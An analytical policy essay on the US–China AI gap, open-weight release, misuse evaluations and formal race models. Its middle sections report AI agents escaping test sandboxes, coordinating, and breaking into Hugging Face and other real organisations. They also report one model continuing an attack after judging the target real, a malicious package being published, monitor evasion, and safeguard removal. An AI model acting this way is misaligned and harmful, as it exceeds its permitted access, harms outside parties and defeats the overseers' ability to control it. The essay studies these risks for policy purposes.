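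AI agents may change that. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that agents let experts test and refine many more designs than before, and could help people remove the safeguards from specialised biology models. GovAI is partly concerned about sophisticated attackers, who already have the hands-on skills that beginners lack. If AI makes these people dangerous first, a biological catastrophe may require less capable AI than the usual picture of an amateur following instructions suggests.

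American developers' safeguards fail too. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models ranged from small ones to large flagships, and 23 were open-weight. Testers asked each question once and did not use jailbreaks. Around a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Another common failure, seen 15 percent of the time, was to warn the user about the danger and then supply the content anyway. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, and China's MiniMax came close behind.

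The pilot's results don't divide neatly between careful American developers and careless Chinese ones. They are also stronger evidence about terrorism in general than about mass catastrophe. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond information openly available online, and nine gave accurate practical help. But the article's example of that help concerns explosives, and a bomb attack is a much smaller danger than an engineered epidemic.

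### Why open weights matter

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or stop others from removing the safeguards. The Tech Against Terrorism pilot included two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed. One complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with 100 percent.

A developer that is behind can still make dangerous capabilities widely available by publishing its model's weights. The leader usually reaches a dangerous level of capability first, but it can limit who uses its model and how if it keeps the model closed. If a follower reaches that level a few months later and publishes its weights, its model will be the first at that level that nobody can control. The follower's release date therefore matters more for misuse by criminals or terrorists than the date the leader reached that level.

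Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which makes it too large to run on a home computer. *Guardrails Under Test* treats this as a temporary obstacle, because someone with enough hardware could offer a copy without safeguards as an online service. Researchers have already removed the safeguards from its predecessor, Kimi K2. It is not publicly known whether K3's safeguards would be harder to remove.

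Sceptics reply that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and familiar tools, that AI mostly makes them more efficient rather than giving them new abilities, and that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of this but argues that an open model with its safeguards removed is also cheap, simple and private. It cites more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those cases show that attackers do use AI, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it. The sceptics' argument is strongest for biological weapons, which require materials, skill and patience that few attackers have shown.

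Open models also help defenders. Lawfare, an American publication on national-security law, quotes a company that ran an open-weight model on its own computers during an attack. The company did in hours what would usually take days, and none of its sensitive data left its systems. Lawfare opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models for reasons like this.

Beijing has so far accepted the risk of releasing open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable danger, because they allowed all three. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open models as a hedge against American chip controls and a way to spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. It suggests Beijing may introduce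 tiered rules to balance these benefits against security. China introduced new AI export controls in autumn 2026, but Wagner and Lindblad write in *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, that these are "not the end of open weight".

### Do followers take fewer precautions?

Chinese developers have lagged in publishing safety work. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic is a competitor and has an interest in the comparison. Its count also excludes any tests that the laboratories ran but did not publish.

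Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, similarly found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Some interviewees blamed American chip controls, which they said leave less computing power for testing. This is plausible, because testing and training compete for the same chips. Still, the companies decide how to divide the chips they have, and they have an obvious reason to argue against the controls.

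China has stricter national rules than the United States in some respects. According to Sheehan, it has the world's most detailed AI regulations, and developers must register and test their models. But Beijing built that system mainly to control the content that AI generates and spreads online. Asia Society reports that the authorities still focus more on information security and political content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A model could therefore pass a demanding Chinese review without being tested for whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

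Chinese institutions have started to fill this gap:

- In February 2025, China launched an association that it presents as its counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a risk framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by what they can do. A model in the red zone should have its development or deployment suspended, whatever its rank. In the laboratory's 2025 tests, every recent frontier model fell in the green or yellow zone.
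- A state-backed testing body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), widened its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks, and a national standards committee set up a working group on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT has since invited companies to register for its 2026 safety tests (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* has the details).

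The Shanghai framework puts the threshold argument into practice, but it comes from a research institute and does not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. Other official steps have been modest. AI Safety in China notes that a new clause on AI in the national Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements, and that guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. It also reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. That finding matters because it comes from inside China and agrees with CAISI's.

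Chinese AI companies did more on safety in the autumn of 2026. Wagner and Lindblad report that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance created a safety department and Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. China's AI regulator also warned about loss of control and AI's role in biological risks. These changes are recent, and a restriction on Moonshot's own service would not affect copies of its models that people have downloaded.

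*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes Concordia AI's platform, which tracks models from 15 leading American and Chinese developers for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, its risk indices rose severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the increase may come from changes in method.

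American developers are ahead on safety, but their own practices are still weak. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) placed no Chinese company in its top three, though its reviewers praised practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents. They also found that the outside reviewers American companies used were not truly independent. By the following summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had fuller safety frameworks, but the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described these as having "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

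The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and its grades depend partly on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, but neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral. The industry's weakest category was preventing a very capable system from escaping human control. The swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems shows that leading developers have this weakness too.

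Developers that are behind appear to take fewer precautions on average, but a company's nationality is a poor predictor of how many it takes. The clearest difference between Chinese and US developers is that Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights.

### What defenders can do with a few months

The best reply to the threshold argument is that a lag gives defenders time they can use. AISI calls this "preparation time," when those with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

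The main example is Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organisations in April 2026. Anthropic reports that developers of the Firefox web browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025. An attacker who later obtained an equally capable model would find those flaws already fixed.

One benefit of being ahead is having time to fix bugs before attackers find them. The seven months between Mythos Preview and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights were long enough for a well-staffed software company to make many such repairs. If Chinese developers had reached the same level at the same time and published their weights immediately, the Firefox team would have been fixing bugs while attackers were finding them.

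They were probably not long enough for everyone. A browser updates itself on most people's computers within days or weeks of a repair. Hospitals, factories and power companies often run old software that they cannot easily replace or switch off, and some of its makers no longer exist. Each organisation has to learn of a flaw, obtain a repair, test it and install it. Access to a better model speeds up the search for flaws, but helps much less with these later steps. For these organisations, D in the formula above may be years.

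Secrecy can use up some of the time defenders have to prepare. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, a security researcher who uses frontier models to anticipate new kinds of attack worries that restricting the best American models would leave defenders with fewer ways to do so. A programme such as Glasswing protects its members directly, but other organisations have to wait for their suppliers to pass on the fixes. Defenders outside the programme are not helpless, though, because researchers can already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often more cheaply.

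Defenders also have to repair flaws before the follower catches up with each new generation of models, because each may find flaws that the last one missed. The lag has to be long enough every time. A leader with a lasting advantage could stay ahead of attackers in well-maintained software indefinitely, but it would not protect systems whose owners take longer to install repairs than the follower takes to catch up.

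Biological defence is slower. Defenders can search a program for flaws before an attack, but they cannot start developing a specific vaccine until the pathogen has been identified. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, which was exceptionally fast, and most people waited longer for a dose. AI may shorten that time, but a lag of four to eight months is shorter than the quickest response so far.

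Some biological defences can work even when the pathogen is unknown. In his reply to Chan, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution suggests screening the people who seek advanced tools for making DNA and other genetic material. Writing a screening rule might take only a few months, but applying it to suppliers in many countries would take longer, and an attacker might need only one supplier that ignored it. O'Hanlon also points out that biological laboratories are much harder to monitor than nuclear plants because they lack a large, distinctive footprint.

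The time needed to prepare for loss of control is harder to estimate, because nobody yet knows what a complete defence would be. If the leader used its lead of some months to discover a reliable way of controlling very capable systems, the lag would be extremely valuable. But a control method protects people only from systems whose developers use it, whereas repairing Firefox protects its users from any attacker who relies on the repaired flaw, whichever model the attacker has. The follower would have to learn the control method, and choose to apply it, before its own models became dangerous.

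## What danger does the leader pose to the country behind it?

If danger depends on capability, the first model to cross a danger threshold will probably be American, although discussions of China's lag usually focus on what Chinese models may soon be able to do. Until a Chinese developer catches up, any accident involving a model that capable will start at an American company. With a seven-month lag, China is exposed for seven months to a danger that it can neither control nor study in its own models, and a longer lag would extend that period.

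The danger also starts before an American company releases a model. Criminals can't misuse a closed model until its developer offers access, but an accident can happen sooner because developers first test new models on their own computers, often with safeguards reduced. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 all happened during such tests.

### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the main intrusion to a research model the company never meant to release. OpenAI was testing how well the model could attack software, using computers that should have had no internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on those tasks found a way online and looked for answers. They also left messages for one another, although they were supposed to work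 separately. By pooling their discoveries, they broke into Hugging Face's servers from 11 July and obtained some private data. Most already had the right answer by then, but many kept going because they had read online about a stricter check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day. One OpenAI team had already seen an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI was not monitoring the models' written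 reasoning during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI then locked away the model's weights and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models this capable use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After a severe alarm, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

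OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, beginning in April. Through a misunderstanding, Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the test computers connected to the internet while telling the models that they were offline. Claude mostly treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. One model, Opus 4.7, continued its attack even after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real. The newest of the three models involved stopped when it reached that conclusion.

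In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then, Anthropic had built a monitor that can block an escape attempt and end the test, isolated its riskiest internal cyber tests more strongly, and asked outside testers to verify before each test that the environment is sealed.

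Only the OpenAI case clearly supports the idea that the most capable models become dangerous first. OpenAI's agents found and combined previously unknown security flaws, which takes considerable skill. Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, so a less capable model from either country could probably have done much the same. The damage in both cases fell far short of a catastrophe, but OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

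### What the companies have not released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and the article contains no test results, so it shows that well-informed people are alarmed but not how great the danger is. The alarm is widespread, though, as more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter calling for slower development.

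OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it protected people in every country, including China, from criminals who might have used it, but not from an accident during Anthropic's own work with the model. Companies also use unreleased models for much more than tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff relied heavily on a model that it had no plans to release, using it for coding, agent work and generating data.

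This hidden lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If the pace has doubled, a company that keeps its best model to itself for three months gets as far ahead of the public as it once would have in six.

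Chinese officials would struggle to check any of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall judgement, which was partly reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

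Developers rely on monitors to catch a model that misbehaves. Usually a second AI model reads the first one's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from AISI, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the results:

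- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed six-minute problems.
- Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox (an isolated test environment) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models.

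The second result is less alarming than it sounds. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a team including the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), found that improvements in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, make models better at reasoning without writing anything down. The team concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. If so, the leader will face this problem first.

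### How a failure in the United States would reach China

One of the Anthropic incidents shows how easily a mistake can spread through shared software. Claude published a malicious package in a public registry where programmers worldwide download code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not been targeting, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic did not say which countries the systems were in, but anyone with access to the registry could have downloaded the package.

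AISI saw similar behaviour in its own cyber tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions, mostly by Claude Mythos 5, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Chinese and American companies build on much of the same open-source software, so malicious code in a popular project could affect both.

China has some protection against failures in American products. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries. Most Chinese businesses kept working because few used CrowdStrike's software. Using different software would help less against agents that search for weaknesses, since they could attack Chinese software too. In another of the Anthropic incidents, Claude scanned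 roughly 9,000 targets before it found one it could break into.

An American financial failure could hurt China without affecting any Chinese computers. Many Chinese exporters are paid in dollars through American banks. If an AI system disabled those banks' payment systems, the exporters would have to wait for their money. A longer crisis would also reduce American demand for Chinese goods. Chinese banks held relatively few of the bad American mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis, yet China's exports fell by about 16 percent in 2009. No AI incident has yet caused anything similar, so this danger remains hypothetical.

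The danger of a misread military signal is also hypothetical, but the Hugging Face case makes it easier to imagine. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company or military supplier instead, Chinese defenders would have seen a skilled intrusion and might have traced it to American computers. OpenAI could not have explained it for more than a week, because the agents broke in on 11 July and its own alarm did not go off until 19 July. In September the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That should help, but a government can only pass on a warning once the company responsible has noticed the problem.

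### How Chinese officials and scholars see the danger

Xi Jinping spoke about controlling AI on 17 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and four days before OpenAI admitted its part. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asked how humanity should "get along with thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He also said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). In the same part of the speech, he urged countries not to overstretch the idea of national security or put one country's security above that of others. These remarks show concern about loss of control in general, but they do not single out American companies as the likely cause.

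Analysts have claimed that Beijing fears an American AI accident more than a Chinese one. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that the Communist Party "likely perceives" the greatest risk in an American company rushing out a new model under pressure from competitors and investors. The think tank reasons that the party cares most about staying in power, that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos would threaten its rule, and that the party believes it has its own developers under control. This is plausible, but the think tank does not quote any Chinese official saying so.

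There is also some evidence against it. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose writer took part in unofficial talks between experts from the two countries, reported in May 2026 that Chinese policymakers and industry figures were still mainly concerned with chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. It was the American experts who raised loss of control and argued that the consequences of a serious accident in the United States would spread rapidly to China. The July incidents may have changed some minds. Chinese observers can also fear American AI as a weapon rather than as a source of accidents, as did the analyst who compared Mythos to a Gatling gun.

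The argument that Washington should govern its own companies first is much better documented. Geopolitechs attributes it to unnamed Chinese experts, who asked why the United States kept racing ahead if it was truly worried about frontier AI. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV made a similar argument in a post attacking Anthropic, demanding that the United States "first investigate its own companies" and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. According to the Center for American Progress, observers widely read the post as setting out China's conditions for the talks then planned for September.

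The think tank replies that the United States already does much of this. State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But the think tank could not tell whether the federal government was investigating OpenAI, and the Trump administration was keeping its framework for reviewing new models secret. CCTV's demand therefore has some merit, especially because only American authorities can regulate the companies where a new danger is likely to appear first. That is no reason for China to wait for them to finish, because Chinese developers match many American capabilities within months, and American rules on releasing models do not stop Chinese developers from publishing their models' weights.

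Some Americans think the evidence from their own side could persuade Beijing. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) say they found a basis for structured dialogue when they presented the risk of loss of control to audiences in Shanghai and Beijing in April. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" of what losing control could look like. The think tank proposed opening the official talks with a technical briefing on the attack, although the two countries do not always mean the same thing by "loss of control".

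### Does the leader's safety research protect the follower?

American developers publish more safety research than Chinese ones, so their models could be safer despite being more capable. The companies' own findings give this objection some support. When OpenAI repeated its cybersecurity test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. In February Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat.

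To investigate where such behaviour comes from, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack outside companies. None of the ordinary Claude models tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. Better training can therefore prevent some of the danger, and the leader has learned something about how to do it.

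But the companies already had many of these methods when the July incidents happened. OpenAI had effective monitors but did not run them on the tests that went wrong. In the spring, Anthropic was creating training exercises faster than it could check them. When it froze changes for about a month, it found problems in more than 10 percent of the exercises it was using. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying that current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior" and cannot align them reliably. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise states that "alignment is not solved". Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

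Safeguards against misuse can hinder the response to an accident. Hugging Face turned to the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 only after safeguards on frontier models blocked its analysis of the attack, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

China's safety depends on whether American safety methods are good enough for capabilities that only American models have. American developers could be more careful than their Chinese competitors and still fail, because they reach each new level of capability first and cannot learn from anyone else's accidents at that level. Chinese developers can learn from American accidents before their own models become as capable, for example by using the accounts OpenAI and Anthropic have published of what went wrong in July.

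## Does a larger gap make a race safer?

In the simplest mathematical model of an AI race, a larger gap between the leader and the follower makes the race safer, and a large enough gap removes the danger. That result depends on the race ending as soon as somebody wins. If the follower still builds its own system afterward, the leader's head start protects the world much less. In another model, a follower can take the greatest risks when it is behind but still has a chance of winning. The numbers in all these models are illustrative, not estimates of the real chance of a disaster.

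### How a lead can buy safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on. In it, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds first. The winning team's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

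A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is the loss a team suffers when its rival wins. At e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its two options are worth

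- about s − Δ if it cuts its precautions and wins;
- s(1 − e) if it stays behind and lets the leader build.

The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 cuts the chance to 20 percent, and a lead of 0.5 or more removes it.

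This is the best formal support for the view that a large lead reduces the need for an agreement. The leader can take every precaution without a promise from the follower, because the follower would rather lose than take the high risk needed to win.

In this formula, a lead of 0.2 means that the follower must accept a chance of disaster 20 percentage points higher than the leader's to draw level. Nobody has converted China's lag in months to that scale. The leader also needs a larger lead to stay safe as enmity (e) increases. A lead of 0.5 is completely safe when e = 0.5, but it leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster when e = 1.

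When the lead is small, both sides gain from an agreement. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the race gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both agreed to complete safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. With a lead of 0.4, the race already gives them 0.8 and 0.4, so they would gain less from the same agreement. With a lead of 0.5, neither would gain anything.

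The follower would still be tempted to cheat. If the leader kept to complete safety, a follower 0.2 behind could win at a safety level just under 0.8 and get a payoff of about 0.8 instead of 0.5. A follower 0.4 behind would get only about 0.6 by cheating. These payoffs are calculated here from the paper's model. A larger lead therefore makes an agreement less valuable but easier to keep.

### If the follower builds too

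Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety precautions. That makes sense if the first powerful AI is so decisive that nobody builds another. If the follower later crosses the danger threshold too, its precautions also matter.

A simple extension, not in the paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose the follower also builds a system after the leader, with a 30 percent chance of disaster. The world then avoids disaster only if neither system causes one, so the chance of avoiding disaster is the leader's safety level multiplied by 0.7.

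| Lead (e = 0.5) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster if only the leader builds | Chance of disaster if the follower builds too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 44% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% | 30% |

A larger lead still helps, but only until the leader is perfectly safe. At that point, the follower's 30 percent risk leaves a 70 percent chance of survival. Cutting that risk to 10 percent would raise the chance of survival to 90 percent.

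The extension could be too pessimistic, because a follower that has already lost the race has less reason to hurry and can learn from the leader's methods and mistakes. The leader might also use its AI to prevent or contain the follower's accident. But the extension could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the leader takes as much care as before. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled a race in which both sides affect the risk. They found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. Safety then works like a public good. Each side's precautions protect it less, because the other side can still cause the disaster, so each has less reason to take them.

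In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) tests the same assumption with a more detailed model. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The leader needs 18 months at full speed and would run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe on its own, figures Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The follower starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast.

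The leader can pause its capability research for 12 months and continue its safety research before the follower catches up. This pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent if the race ends when the first country finishes, but only from 99 to 94 percent if the follower continues until it finishes too.

Gan assumes that a six-month lag lets the leader pause for up to 12 months, because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower soon has less to learn and must rely on its own slower research. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would extend the longest possible pause to about 15 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 29 to 18 percent. Only about 4 of those 11 percentage points come directly from slowing the follower. The other 7 come from the leader using the extra time to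 pause, so a wider lead reduces the risk much less if the leader keeps racing. These estimates also depend on the assumption that the race ends when one side finishes.

### Luck, information and desperate followers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a higher score only makes a country more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a number they call "decisiveness". With a score lead of 0.2, for example, their formula gives the leader a 73 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 5 and 98 percent at 20. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When small differences in performance settle the race, cutting a few precautions can greatly improve a country's chances.

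Knowing the size of the gap can make a race safer or more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when the teams know neither capability and 67 percent when they know both. Teams that learn they are close cut their precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, except in highly decisive races, the risk was lower when countries knew each other's capabilities than when each knew only its own, because countries that discovered they were far apart competed less.

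Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) also disagree about openness and speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Kreps fears a long period in which countries misjudge each other's capabilities, and argues that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because companies under competitive pressure already cut corners on safety. Publishing the size of the gap could reassure Washington if the gap is large and alarm both countries if it is small.

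A gap can also make the follower reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a country can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The follower may catch up in the meantime.

A larger gap can raise or lower the risk, depending on the level of enmity and how far behind the follower is. When enmity is moderate or the follower is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. When enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to win, the follower gambles on a version it does not fully understand. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the follower can achieve the same performance more safely. Extending a lead over a follower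 that is already far behind might therefore persuade it to give up, while pushing a nearly equal rival slightly further back might make it desperate enough to gamble.

The result depends on a follower being able to win with inferior technology, and on both countries becoming perfectly safe once they fully master the technology. Stafford and colleagues found broadly similar patterns when they removed the perfectly safe stage. They also warn against using the model as a reason to help or hinder one side, because reducing enmity may work better.

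Safety knowledge has a similarly mixed effect. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, the leader and the follower both hold back if the most powerful version of the technology carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both use it at once. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both countries would now use technology they would otherwise have left alone. Larger improvements would still reduce the danger. When enmity is high, countries may already be using their most powerful technology, so making it safer is more likely to help.

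Gan's results are more favourable to sharing safety research. When both countries finish and the leader pauses for as long as it can, the chance of catastrophe falls from 94 to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader. It falls to 47 percent if the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. But Gan fixes the follower's speed in advance, so the model leaves out the possibility that safer technology would encourage the follower to take more risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the US-China race, has a different limitation, because it assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same rate.

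### Does a gap help or hinder an agreement?

A large lead can make the leader more willing to slow down and the follower less willing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that choose between racing and pausing. A country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, while one that wins after pausing causes none. A pausing country can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a complete stop.

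Whether each country races or pauses depends mainly on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. Suppose both countries think a loss of control is twice as bad as winning safely is good, and that losing the race safely is worth nothing. Suppose also that there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. If the two are level in capability, a mutual pause is stable, because neither gains by breaking it. A mutual race is also stable, so they need enough trust in each other to choose the pause.

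Now give the leader an advantage of 0.2 on the model's scale, enough to win 88 percent of the time when both take the same precautions. The leader pauses whatever the follower does. The follower races, because the leader's caution gives it a better chance of winning. It would join the pause only if it thought a disaster was about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times when the countries are level. (These figures are calculated here from the paper's formulas.)

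The chance of disaster is then about 6 percent, because the follower wins 38 percent of the time and fails in 15 percent of those cases. That is lower than the 15 percent risk of a mutual race but higher than the risk of a mutual pause. With a lead of 0.5, the risk falls below half a percent. In this model, a very large lead can be almost as good as an agreement, but a moderate one is not. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country that loses might still build its own system, which would make these risk estimates too low.

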